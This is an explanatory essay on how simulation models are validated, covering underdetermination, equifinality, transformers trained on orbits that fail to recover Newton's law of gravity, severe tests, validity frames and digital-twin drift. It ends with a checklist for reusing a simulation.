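This argument applies to every scientific theory, as Oreskes and colleagues accept, so it gives no special reason to distrust simulations. They also argue, more practically, that a complicated model contains many assumptions besides the one a scientist wants to test, and can therefore match the data for many different reasons. Two models may match the data equally well but make different predictions about something nobody has measured. Philosophers then say that the data *underdetermine* the model.

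Errors can also cancel. In a simple model of steady groundwater, the water level depends on how much rain soaks in and how easily water moves through the rock. If a modeller overestimates both by a factor of two, the computed levels stay the same, but the simulated water moves twice as fast. A pollutant that would take 100 years to reach a village well takes 50 in the model. Measuring water levels in more wells would not reveal the mistake.

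Even a model that has matched the past for good reasons may not match the future. An error too small to notice in ten years of records can become large over the thousands of years for which nuclear waste stays dangerous, and the climate or the rock may change in the meantime. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five follow-up studies in which researchers checked the predictions of models that had been adjusted to past data. None of the predictions was accurate. Five cases are too few to show how often this happens, but common causes included a wrong idea of how the system worked and a record too short to include the full range of natural conditions.

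Modellers often try to guard against this by adjusting the model to half of their data and testing it on the other half. Oreskes and colleagues reply that models usually fail this test, and that modellers then adjust them to match the second half too, which leaves no data for testing. This criticism applies to what modellers do after a failed test rather than to the test itself, since a modeller who reported the failure would have learned something.

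### Confirming a claim about use

Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can *confirm* a model, meaning that they can support it to some degree. Parker, in *Model Evaluation*, thinks even this concedes too much. Modellers usually know from the start that their model is false, because they have simplified it on purpose, so it makes little sense to collect evidence that it is true. Doing so is also risky, because people who treat a good match with observations as support for the whole model may trust its other results, including those that its simplifications have distorted.

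Parker would have evaluators confirm a narrower claim, that the model is adequate for a stated purpose. They can sometimes test this directly, for example by checking a model's predictions of a wind farm's power output on a sample of days. If the predictions are accurate enough on 100 days chosen at random, evaluators can be 95 percent confident that the model fails on no more than about 3 percent of days like those. They learn much less if all 100 days had steady winds.

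Nobody wants to test a model of a reactor accident against a real accident. Evaluators can instead check how well it predicts the spread of other materials in other places, but Parker warns that success on flat ground would be weak evidence about a reactor among hills. The groundwater model above shows why what a model is used to claim matters more than how closely it fits the data. The same well data support using it to predict water levels under present conditions, but give almost no support to using it to predict when a pollutant will arrive.

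Parker's reply does not escape the logical point, since an inadequate model can also pass a test by luck. But we can test a claim about a definite set of uses by sampling them, which we can't do for the claim that a model is true. Oreskes and colleagues anticipated part of the reply and objected to it. Some scientists assessing a proposed waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada had said that a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues answered that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. They also think that success in very different conditions supports a model's underlying ideas, even if those conditions are irrelevant to its intended use. Someone who tests only for the purpose at hand will miss that evidence.

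### Masses that orbits cannot reveal

More data does not always remove underdetermination. Even if astronomers could measure the position of every planet and moon perfectly, forever, they could not work out the mass of any of them from these positions alone.

Each body accelerates towards every other body at a rate of Gm/r², where m is the other body's mass. If we double every mass and halve the gravitational constant G, this becomes

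(G/2)(2m)/r² = Gm/r².

No acceleration changes, so bodies that start from the same positions with the same velocities follow exactly the same paths. Adding relativity does not help, because the extra turning of Mercury's orbit also depends on G and the Sun's mass only through their product.

The orbits of satellites show that G times the Earth's mass is 3.986 × 10¹⁴ cubic metres per second squared. With the accepted value of G, 6.674 × 10⁻¹¹, the Earth's mass is 5.97 × 10²⁴ kilograms. With half that value, it would be 11.9 × 10²⁴ kilograms. Choosing between them requires measuring the pull of an object whose mass is already known, as Henry Cavendish did in 1798 with lead balls. The pull between such objects is so weak that physicists still know G to only about five significant figures, compared with about ten for G times the Sun's mass.

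A spacecraft navigator can ignore this because only the product of G and the Earth's mass affects the route, but a geologist needs the mass itself to work out the Earth's density. With the accepted value of G, the Earth is on average about 5.5 times as dense as water. That is roughly twice the density of its surface rocks, so its interior must contain something denser. If G were half as large and the product the same, the Earth would be about 11 times as dense as water, close to the density of lead, and geologists would need a very different account of its composition.

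### Enough circles will fit any path

Ancient astronomers described a planet's motion with an epicycle, a small circle whose centre travels round a larger one. One can put a third circle on the epicycle, a fourth on the third, and so on. With enough circles, each turning at a steady speed, this method can approximate any smooth closed path as closely as one likes. This is a result of Fourier analysis, which mathematicians developed long after astronomers stopped using epicycles for planets.

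The method works even for paths with corners, such as that of an imaginary planet that travels round a square at constant speed. The largest circle turns once per lap. The second has a ninth of the largest circle's radius and turns three times per lap in the opposite direction. The third has a twenty-fifth of the largest circle's radius and turns five times per lap in the original direction. The computed path misses each corner by 7 percent of the length of a side with two circles, and by 1.4 percent with ten.

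A close fit is no evidence that circles carry real planets round, because an astronomer with enough circles could have fitted a square orbit, which no planet has. Circles fitted to a square orbit would also predict the next lap as well as the last one, so correct predictions of new positions would not be much evidence either.

Ptolemy wrote the standard account of epicycles in the second century. His success was a real achievement because he used only a few circles for each planet. Oreskes and colleagues say his astronomy was extremely well confirmed for centuries. Its weakness was easier to see in quantities he had not fitted. His model of the Moon gave reasonable directions, but it made the Moon's distance vary by a factor of nearly two. The Moon should therefore look almost twice as wide at some times as at others, and anybody can see that it doesn't.

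### Equifinality

Hydrologists call this problem *equifinality*. Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, uses the word to mean that many different models, or many settings of one model, fit the same observations acceptably. The word came from the study of landforms, where very different histories can produce similar hills and valleys.

Modellers usually respond by searching for the best-fitting settings. Beven thinks this hides the problem. When researchers try thousands of settings, they commonly find good fits scattered widely, and the best setting may change with a different year of data. He would keep every setting that is hard to reject on the data and look at how far their predictions differ. He expects equifinality even for a mathematically perfect model if the measurements contain errors.

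*Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers already knew the true settings of a climate model. The settings that best reproduced its clouds and radiation were still far from the true ones for most quantities. Running the model with more combinations of settings did not solve the problem.

A result from November 2026 shows how much uncertainty a good fit can hide. Water returns from land to the air partly by evaporating from soil and wet leaves and partly by passing through plants, which is called transpiration. Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models*, trained ten versions of a global model that combines physical equations with neural networks. Scientists can estimate the total water returned from observations,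 but the model's training data did not include transpiration's share of it. Under the ordinary procedure, the versions differed only in their random starting values, and their estimates of that share differed by about 3 percentage points. Someone who saw only these ten might have thought that the data had determined the share.

The team then trained ten more versions together, using a method designed to drive their estimates of transpiration apart without worsening the fit. Their estimates of the plants' share differed by about 49 percentage points. On new data, all ten fitted better than the worst of the ordinary ten. Anyone using such a model to predict how a forest will respond to drought needs to know the plants' share, because plants control transpiration by closing the pores in their leaves.

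The team tested only one model, and knowledge from outside the model might rule out some of the ten versions. Even so, the result is a good reason not to measure uncertainty by rerunning a program with different random numbers and seeing whether the answers agree.

### A network that predicts orbits without the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the old question about epicycles to neural networks. They asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law of gravity behind them. Kepler had described the planets' ellipses before Newton explained them with a force, and the team wanted to know whether the network had got beyond description.

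They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. The simulations included the star's pull on each planet but not the planets' pull on one another. The team recorded the positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict which bin came next. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers.

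The model predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that each planet stays where it was.

The team used a test they call an inductive bias probe to find out what else the network had learned. An inductive bias is a tendency to prefer some patterns over others when generalising from a few examples. In Newtonian physics, an orbit's future depends on its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The team made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the answer was a simple function of this state, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. They looked at how the copies generalised to other orbits.

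A network that had organised what it learned around the Newtonian state should give similar answers for orbits in similar states. But the copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones. For comparison, the team fitted simple models that received the true state directly.

Then they tested forces. They gave the network the true force at 1 percent of the recorded points in our own solar system, trained it further on these, and asked for the rest. The predicted forces were poor. In a larger test, they trained it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and tried it on another 1,000. They used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers, and repeated the search on five random samples. The correct formula is

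F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star. The search never found it. One of the formulas it did find was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)),

which does not contain the distance at all. Neither did two of the others. The same search found the correct law all five times when the team applied it to a simple method that had access to the true state.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. That conclusion seems too strong, because all five samples came from the same 1,000 systems and a search program will produce some formula even when no simple one fits. The results clearly show that the network's answers did not follow Newton's law, but they are weaker evidence that the answers followed five other laws.

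The larger test was also harder for the network than for the comparison method. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's own mass, but a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same orbit, so positions give almost no information about that mass. To allow for this, the team supplied the true force at two moments in each of the 1,000 test systems. The network could then have calculated the other forces from the changing distance. For our own solar system, the team also scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. This removes the masses from the problem, but the network still did badly. Missing information about mass therefore cannot fully explain its poor performance.

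The team's tests on the board game Othello gave a clue to what such networks learn. Their transformer's preferred next move was legal 99.9 percent of the time. But when they trained networks to report the whole board, the reported board was often wrong, though it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Earlier training had rewarded the networks for predicting moves, which doesn't require distinguishing between boards that allow the same moves.

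### Built-in assumptions that changed the result

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tried to find the cause of the failure by changing how the network received its data, starting with the 7,000 bins. Each bin began with an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the original network had learned this only roughly. In its internal codes, a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly can hardly work out distances, which it needs to work out gravity.

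They therefore gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors in each prediction fed into the next, so simulated planets flew off into space or fell into the sun. Adding random errors to the positions during training taught the networks to correct such mistakes. With the right amount of noise, these networks predicted orbits better than networks that used bins.

The forces still did not appear clearly. What changed this was limiting how far back the network could look. Under Newton's laws, two recent positions are enough to calculate the next one. For a short time step Δt,

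next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)².

A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse through them and continue along the curve, but a network given only two has to compute the acceleration due to gravity.

Liu and colleagues checked how accurately they could read each kind of quantity from the networks' internal activity, again using R²:

| Positions the network can see | Forces | Shape of the ellipse |
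|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks with the longer view also predicted positions more accurately, so a researcher choosing by prediction error would have picked a network that contained ellipses over one that contained forces.

These experiments show that a transformer trained to predict can avoid the original failure. A network could predict accurately with or without computing forces, and its design determined which it learned to do. But Liu and colleagues chose a limit of two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need only two. Someone looking for an unknown law would not know what limit to set.

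The two studies also used different tests. Liu and colleagues simulated one planet at a time around stars of equal mass, and looked for forces inside the network. They did not show that their network could apply those forces to a new task, which the network of Vafa and colleagues had failed to do. The ellipse is exactly right for one planet and one star, and its difference from a model based on forces matters only to someone who wants to add a second planet or fire a rocket engine.

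### Neptune, Vulcan and severe tests

A defender of fit can accept all these cases and reply that some matches are much better evidence than others. Reproducing data the modeller has already used is the easiest test, so Zeigler and Sarjoughian make it their lowest grade of validity. Predicting new data is harder because the modeller can no longer adjust the model to match. But the transformer predicted new solar systems very well and still got the forces wrong. Testing a model on new data of the same kind can reveal that it was fitted to random noise, but can't distinguish between two models that make the same predictions for all data of that kind.

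Under the philosopher Deborah Mayo's stricter standard, a claim passes a *severe test* if it agrees with the result and would very probably have failed had it been false. The discovery of Neptune is an example. By the 1840s, Uranus was more than an arcminute from its predicted position. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England independently supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and calculated where that planet should be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin pointed a telescope at Le Verrier's position and found Neptune within a degree of it. If Le Verrier's calculation had been worthless, a planet at a random point along the zodiac would have had only about a 1 in 180 chance of being that close.

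The test was severe for the planet's direction but not for everything else in the calculation. Le Verrier's predicted planet was about twice as heavy as Neptune, and its orbit was about 20 percent too wide. A heavier planet farther away can pull on Uranus much as a lighter, closer one does, so the two errors partly cancelled.

In 1859 Le Verrier used the same reasoning to explain the extra turning of Mercury's orbit. An unseen planet close to the Sun, with a suitable mass and distance, could account for it as well as Neptune had accounted for the irregularities in Uranus's orbit. An amateur astronomer reported seeing such a planet cross the Sun, and Le Verrier accepted the report. Astronomers searched for this planet, Vulcan, for decades before general relativity explained the motion without it.

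Oreskes and colleagues point out that when a prediction fails, scientists know that something is wrong but not necessarily what. The error was in the list of planets when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, and in the law of gravity when Mercury did. The two misfits looked much the same on paper, and Le Verrier's success with Uranus gave him good reason to expect an unseen planet in Mercury's case too. Astronomers could tell the cases apart only by looking for the planets.

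### When policy changes the fit

Another way to separate models that fit past data equally well is to change the system and compare their predictions with what happens. Economists have argued for decades about how much this test matters, because governments use economic models to decide which changes to make.

Milton Friedman argued in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics" that we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. In one of his examples, we predict where a tree's leaves will be densest by supposing that each leaf deliberately seeks as much sunlight as possible. Leaves do not deliberate, but Friedman thought the assumption was acceptable because the prediction is usually right.

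In a 1976 paper, Robert Lucas argued that the relations economic modellers had fitted to past data would change when policy changed. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy leads them to behave differently.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose that unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected:

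unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with everything in percent. For years people expect inflation of 2 percent, while actual inflation varies between 0 and 4. An economist who knows nothing about expectations will find that

unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

fits the record perfectly. The government then raises inflation to 6 percent for good, expecting unemployment to fall to 4 percent. It may do so briefly. But once people expect 6 percent inflation, unemployment goes back to 6 percent, and the country has higher prices and no extra jobs.

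Friedman warned in the late 1960s that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would disappear in this way. He could say that the formula fails Friedman's own test, because it wrongly predicts the effects of the policy. That reply is fair, and it narrows the disagreement. But a government wants to know whether to trust the formula before it changes the policy, when it only has data from the old one. It needs some reason to think the relation will survive the change, and an important part of that reason is whether the model is realistic about how people form their expectations. The leaf theory has the same limit. It works on a living tree, but the leaves of a cut branch will not rearrange themselves towards a lamp.

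### When two models must share a hidden variable

Two models can make the same predictions even when their internal quantities are unrelated, as the plants' share of transpiration shows. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove conditions under which this cannot happen. In their setup, Alice's and Bob's models assign the same probabilities to two sets of observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her hidden variable can be worked out from Bob's, whatever his is.

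The theorem assumes that each person's hidden variables account for the whole connection between the two sets of observations, so someone who knows those variables learns nothing more about one set from the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition *mediation*. Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable also satisfies *redundancy*, meaning that either set of observations alone is enough to determine it. They call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*.

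The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two distant parts of the gas have the same temperature, so measuring either part thoroughly reveals it. Once we know the temperature, the detailed motions of the molecules in one part give no information about those in the other.

The proof starts from the fact that Bob's variable accounts for the whole connection between the two sets of observations. It must therefore contain everything they have in common, including Alice's variable, which each set determines. For the converse, Bob is free to use either set of observations as his hidden variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each set determines her variable.

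The theorem helps explain why some of the earlier cases are worse than others. Suppose two programs predict the same slightly inaccurate telescope measurements of a planet, one using an ellipse and the other using forces. The measurements from odd years alone determine the orbit almost exactly, and so do those from even years. Given the orbit, the errors in the two sets are independent. The orbit is therefore very nearly a natural latent, and anyone who understood the force program could recover the ellipse from it. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. The theorem doesn't guarantee the same for the planet's mass, because neither set of measurements determines it.

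The theorem's conditions are demanding, because Alice and Bob have to agree about the probabilities and about how to divide the observations, and many systems have no natural latent. The theorem also concerns only whether their models can be translated into each other, not whether either model is true. Two astronomers who believed in epicycles might translate each other's circles perfectly and still be wrong about what moves the planets.

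## Reusing a simulation outside the conditions it was tested in

Engineers rarely write a new simulation if they can adapt one that already works. It may have passed every test, but those tests covered only certain conditions, and whoever reuses it has to work out which of those conditions mattered.

Spiegel, Reynolds and Brogan (2005), in *A Case Study of Model Context for Simulation Composability and Reusability*, studied how hard it is to list everything that could make a model wrong. They held a contest to do this for a problem from introductory physics, a ball falling through a fluid such as air.

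### A falling ball with 29 conditions

The model's ball is a perfectly smooth sphere. Gravity pulls it down with a constant acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared, and buoyancy pushes it up with a force equal to the weight of the fluid it displaces. As the ball speeds up, it also has to speed up some of the fluid around it, which the model treats as a form of drag. The remaining force is ordinary drag,

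½ρv² × (πd²/4) × c,

where ρ is the density of the fluid, v is the ball's speed, d is its diameter and c is its drag coefficient. The coefficient depends on the Reynolds number, vd/ν, where ν is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. In the model, c stays at 0.5 between Reynolds numbers of 400 and 300,000. It then drops to about 0.08, because the flow close to the ball becomes turbulent and leaves a narrower wake.

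Nine students and faculty members had two weeks to list the conditions under which someone might reuse a model of a ball and get wrong results, with a small prize for the longest list. They could ignore errors in how a program solves the model's equations. A typical entry is that the results may be wrong if the ball's mass changes.

The combined list has 29 entries. The best three contestants found 21, 19 and 16 of them, so even the winner missed eight.

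Nineteen of the conditions are *invariant*, meaning they concern things the model assumes never change, such as the ball's shape or the fluid's density. A user can check these once, before the run. Three are *dynamic*, because they depend on the ball's speed. That speed must stay well below the speeds of sound and light, and the Reynolds number must stay between 0.01 and 10 million. A program has to keep checking these as the ball falls. The other seven are *inter-object* conditions, which concern how the ball, the fluid and the Earth affect one another. For example, the ball must not dissolve in the fluid, and it must be much lighter than the Earth.

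Connecting the model to others multiplies the conditions on how objects affect each other. Three objects make three pairs, and six make fifteen. Spiegel and colleagues suggest assuming that two objects have no effect on each other unless a modeller specifies one, but they warn that modellers may then leave out a real effect by accident. For instance, a ball falling close behind another meets less drag.

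The study is too small to show how many conditions people usually miss. The scores also depend on the combined list, which Spiegel and colleagues do not claim is complete, and its entries differ greatly in importance. Forgetting the speed of sound, for example, is a much worse mistake than forgetting general relativity. At least one entry needs correcting. It requires the ball to be much wider than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, to rule out quantum uncertainty, but an atom is far wider than that and still shows quantum effects. Even so, the contest shows that capable people with plenty of time can overlook many of the conditions a very simple model depends on.

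Two people who list conditions separately can roughly estimate how many they both missed. Suppose Ann lists 20 conditions and Ben lists 15, with 12 on both lists. Ben found 60 percent of Ann's conditions. If he also found 60 percent of all conditions, the total is 25. Their combined lists contain 23, so about two are missing. The true number is probably higher, because people tend to overlook the same obscure conditions.

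### A golf ball and a cannonball

The list is more useful when someone has a particular reuse in mind, such as simulating a golf ball, which breaks the condition that the ball is smooth. Its dimples make the flow turbulent sooner, so the drop in drag comes at a Reynolds number of about 40,000 (about 14 metres per second in air) instead of 400,000 (about 140 metres per second).

| Speed of the golf ball | Reynolds number | Drag if smooth | Drag with dimples |
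|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, after falling 5 metres | 28,000 | High | High |
| 32 m/s, the model's limit in a long fall | 91,000 | High | Low |
| 70 m/s, a good drive | 200,000 | High | Low |
| 150 m/s, faster than any golfer can hit it | 430,000 | Low | Low |

A user can apply the model unchanged to a golf ball dropped from five metres, even though the ball isn't smooth, but not to one dropped from an aircraft. The model predicts that the ball's speed will level off at about 32 metres per second, but if the dimples halve the drag coefficient, it will reach about 46. The user then needs a new formula for the coefficient.

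The model needs more changes before it can simulate a cannonball fired at 800 metres per second. The ball moves sideways as well as up and down, so the model needs a second dimension. The ball also travels more than twice as fast as sound, and the model leaves out the extra drag from shock waves. If the ball is 15 centimetres across, its Reynolds number is about 8 million, which is within the model's permitted range, and the model gives a drag coefficient of 0.18. The real coefficient at that speed is close to 1, so a user who checked only the Reynolds number would underestimate the drag by a factor of about five.

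The air also thins with height. In the First World War, gunners found that shells flew farther when fired at a steeper angle than they had thought best, because the shells spent more time in thin air. A model that assumes constant air density would give the wrong angle for maximum range.

The cannonball seems to change several of the other conditions that Spiegel and colleagues list, although they say it changes none of them. Their list requires constant pressure, temperature and viscosity, all of which change with height. It also ignores the Earth's rotation, which can move a shell's landing point by tens of metres in a one-minute flight.

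### Writing down where a model works

The conditions listed for a model may include constant fluid density. No fluid meets that condition exactly, and the user may not know how close is close enough. *Foundations of Validating Reusable Behavioral Models in Engineering Design Problems* (Malak and Paredis, 2004) proposes that the model's maker should provide in advance a *validity description*, which gives an upper limit on the model's error under stated conditions. The user then checks that her whole intended use falls within those conditions and that the error limit is small enough for her purpose.

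Their example is Newton's equation F = ma, which assumes that the mass m is constant. They compare it with a fuller equation,

F = ma + (rate of change of m) × v.

Leaving out the last term causes an error of at most the highest rate of change in mass times the highest speed. If the mass changes by at most 10⁻⁹ kilograms per second and the speed stays below 1,000 metres per second, the error is at most 10⁻⁶ newtons. Malak and Paredis calculate that a force of 10 newtons accelerates a body of 100 ± 10 kilograms at 0.101 ± 0.011 metres per second squared. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from not knowing the mass exactly.

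The limit on the error in F = ma depends on the speed and the change in mass, though neither appears in the equation. A model's maker therefore has to state conditions on quantities that the model leaves out. The user also has to check the range over which her input data are reliable. If a model works between −20 and 50 degrees, and the data are reliable only between 0 and 80, she can trust the predictions only between 0 and 50.

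A validity description saves users from guessing whether an assumption is close enough to the truth, but it does not protect them from a quantity that nobody thought of. Malak and Paredis point out that their own example ignores relativity. Their conditions also leave out exhaust speed. The fuller equation is right for a cart that collects rain falling straight down, but a rocket's motion also depends on the speed of its exhaust. They leave open how makers should choose the quantities, and they accept that users have to take the maker's word for the limit. Stating wider conditions makes a model useful to more people, but usually means admitting a larger error.

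Mittal, Eslampanah and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Validity Frames*, start from measurements. A *validity frame* is the set of conditions under which a model is close enough to its target. They measured a resistor, a component that limits electric current, at five temperatures from 31 to 180 °C. They then compared the results with two models, allowing a difference of 0.1 ohms. One model treats the resistance as constant. The other uses

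R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)),

where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, T is the present temperature and α depends on the material.

The constant model passed at the four lower temperatures and failed at 180 °C, so the team inferred that it is valid from 31 to 144 °C, the highest temperature at which it passed. An engineer whose circuit stays within that range can use the constant model, which takes less computing than the other model, which passed all five tests. The team also records failures and the size of every difference, so someone who needs accuracy to 0.05 ohms can apply that stricter tolerance to the old results without repeating the experiment.

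This procedure guards against trusting a model at temperatures where it has already failed, but it relies on inferring how the model performs between the tested temperatures. That is reasonable for a resistor, because its resistance changes smoothly. It would be riskier for a model of a footbridge, which might be accurate for slow walkers and runners but wrong at the one pace in between that makes the bridge sway. The resistor's frame also covers only temperature, and the team notes that the simple model fails at high voltages and frequencies as well.

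### Watching for drift

Even a carefully measured validity frame can go out of date, because the target may change. A *digital twin* is a simulation that people keep updating with measurements from one real system. *Experimental Frame–System Under Test (EFSUT)* (Zeigler, 2026) describes a design for a digital twin of a mite-infested orchard. A farmer might use it to decide when to release predators that eat the mites.

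Each season, the program compares its predictions with new counts from the orchard and recalibrates if the difference exceeds a tolerance. The new settings replace the old ones only if the twin, using them, still agrees with trusted reference models and reproduces what happened in the orchard.

This guards against the slow loss of accuracy that a single round of validation cannot reveal. But the monitor detects drift only after predictions have gone wrong, and only in quantities that somebody measures. Recalibration can also hide a mistake. Suppose the mites multiply because a new species has arrived that the predators won't eat. The program could match the new counts by making the simulated mites breed faster. It would then fit this season's data but still recommend releasing more predators, which would do little good.

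Zeigler recognises that a model that fails validation may need a new structure rather than new settings. But the model in this example might well pass, especially if the farmer validates it against the same counts he used to recalibrate it. The design also has a gap. If the new settings fail the checks, the program continues with the old ones, which have already drifted out of tolerance, so someone needs to warn the farmer. Zeigler does not report a trial in a real orchard.

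### When makers and users are strangers

*Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* (Bokulich and Parker, 2021) extends the approach of Parker's *Model Evaluation* to data and to *data models*, which are processed data such as corrected rainfall figures. On this view, whether data are good enough depends on who is using them and for what purpose. If a rain gauge collects 35 millimetres in a strong wind, the reading is probably too low, but it can still show that more than 10 millimetres fell. A meteorologist who also has wind measurements and a correction formula may be able to use the reading to answer harder questions.

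People often use data in ways its collectors never imagined. The Mars rover Curiosity carries accelerometers for navigation. Kevin Lewis and colleagues recalibrated their readings and used them to measure how gravity changed as the rover climbed the foothills of Mount Sharp, a mountain inside a crater. The results implied that the rock below had a low density. This suggests that sediment never filled the crater to the mountain's full height of five kilometres, because its weight would have packed the rock more tightly.

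Wallis's objection to judging data by purpose applies when the people who make the data are not the people who use them. In research on microbiomes, the communities of microbes that live in places such as the human gut, a laboratory might sort DNA from gut bacteria into groups and discard very rare sequences as probable errors. The resulting data would suit a comparison of common species but not a search for a rare pathogen. The laboratory cannot judge its data for a search it has never heard of, and the person searching may not know what the laboratory discarded. Hug et al. (2025) point out that many people who create such data also use data themselves. The two groups therefore overlap, but a person who creates one dataset may still know little about how someone else made another.

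Bokulich and Parker already recommend part of a remedy by suggesting that people record why they collected the data and how the data have since been changed. The original purpose helps a later user guess which errors the collectors took care to avoid. The changes can alter the findings. For example, astronomers counted three planets around the star Gliese 581, then six after adding a second dataset, then three again after correcting for noise and the star's activity.

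Such a record works well for users who can interpret it, as Lewis's team could. It is less helpful when the history is incomplete, and the falling-ball contest suggests that it often will be. Wallis's objection therefore seems strong as a point about who can make the judgement, but it doesn't refute the claim that the data either are or are not good enough for finding the pathogen.

The objection is weaker for simulations in one respect, because a user who has the program can run it under new conditions and compare the results with new measurements. A user of data cannot recover sequences that a laboratory has deleted. Someone who receives only a simulation's output, such as a table of planetary positions, is in much the same situation as a user of data.

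Engineers also have to share models with people they don't know. In an example from Malak and Paredis, a government wants to use a tank model supplied by the company that built the tank. With a validity description, the company states the model's error and the government decides whether it is small enough. This is a good reply to Wallis, because the maker does not have to know the user's purpose. But the maker still has to guess which errors users will care about. Someone describing the falling ball model must choose whether to state a limit on the error in the ball's speed, its landing time or its temperature.

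### A checklist for reuse

1. Write down the new purpose, the output it needs and the largest acceptable error.
2. Find out what the makers used the simulation for, how they tested it and what they have changed since.
3. Ask at least two people to list separately the conditions it depends on, including quantities that the model leaves out. Compare the lists.
4. Mark every condition that the new use breaks. Estimate the error that each one causes, and replace the part of the model responsible if the error is too large.
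5. Check that the model and its input data both cover the whole range of the new use. Run new tests where they don't, and wherever something might go wrong between the old test points.
6. Make the program check any condition that can change during a run, and give a warning if it fails.
7. If the target may change, decide in advance how much drift is acceptable, which fresh data will test a recalibration, and what users should do if it fails.
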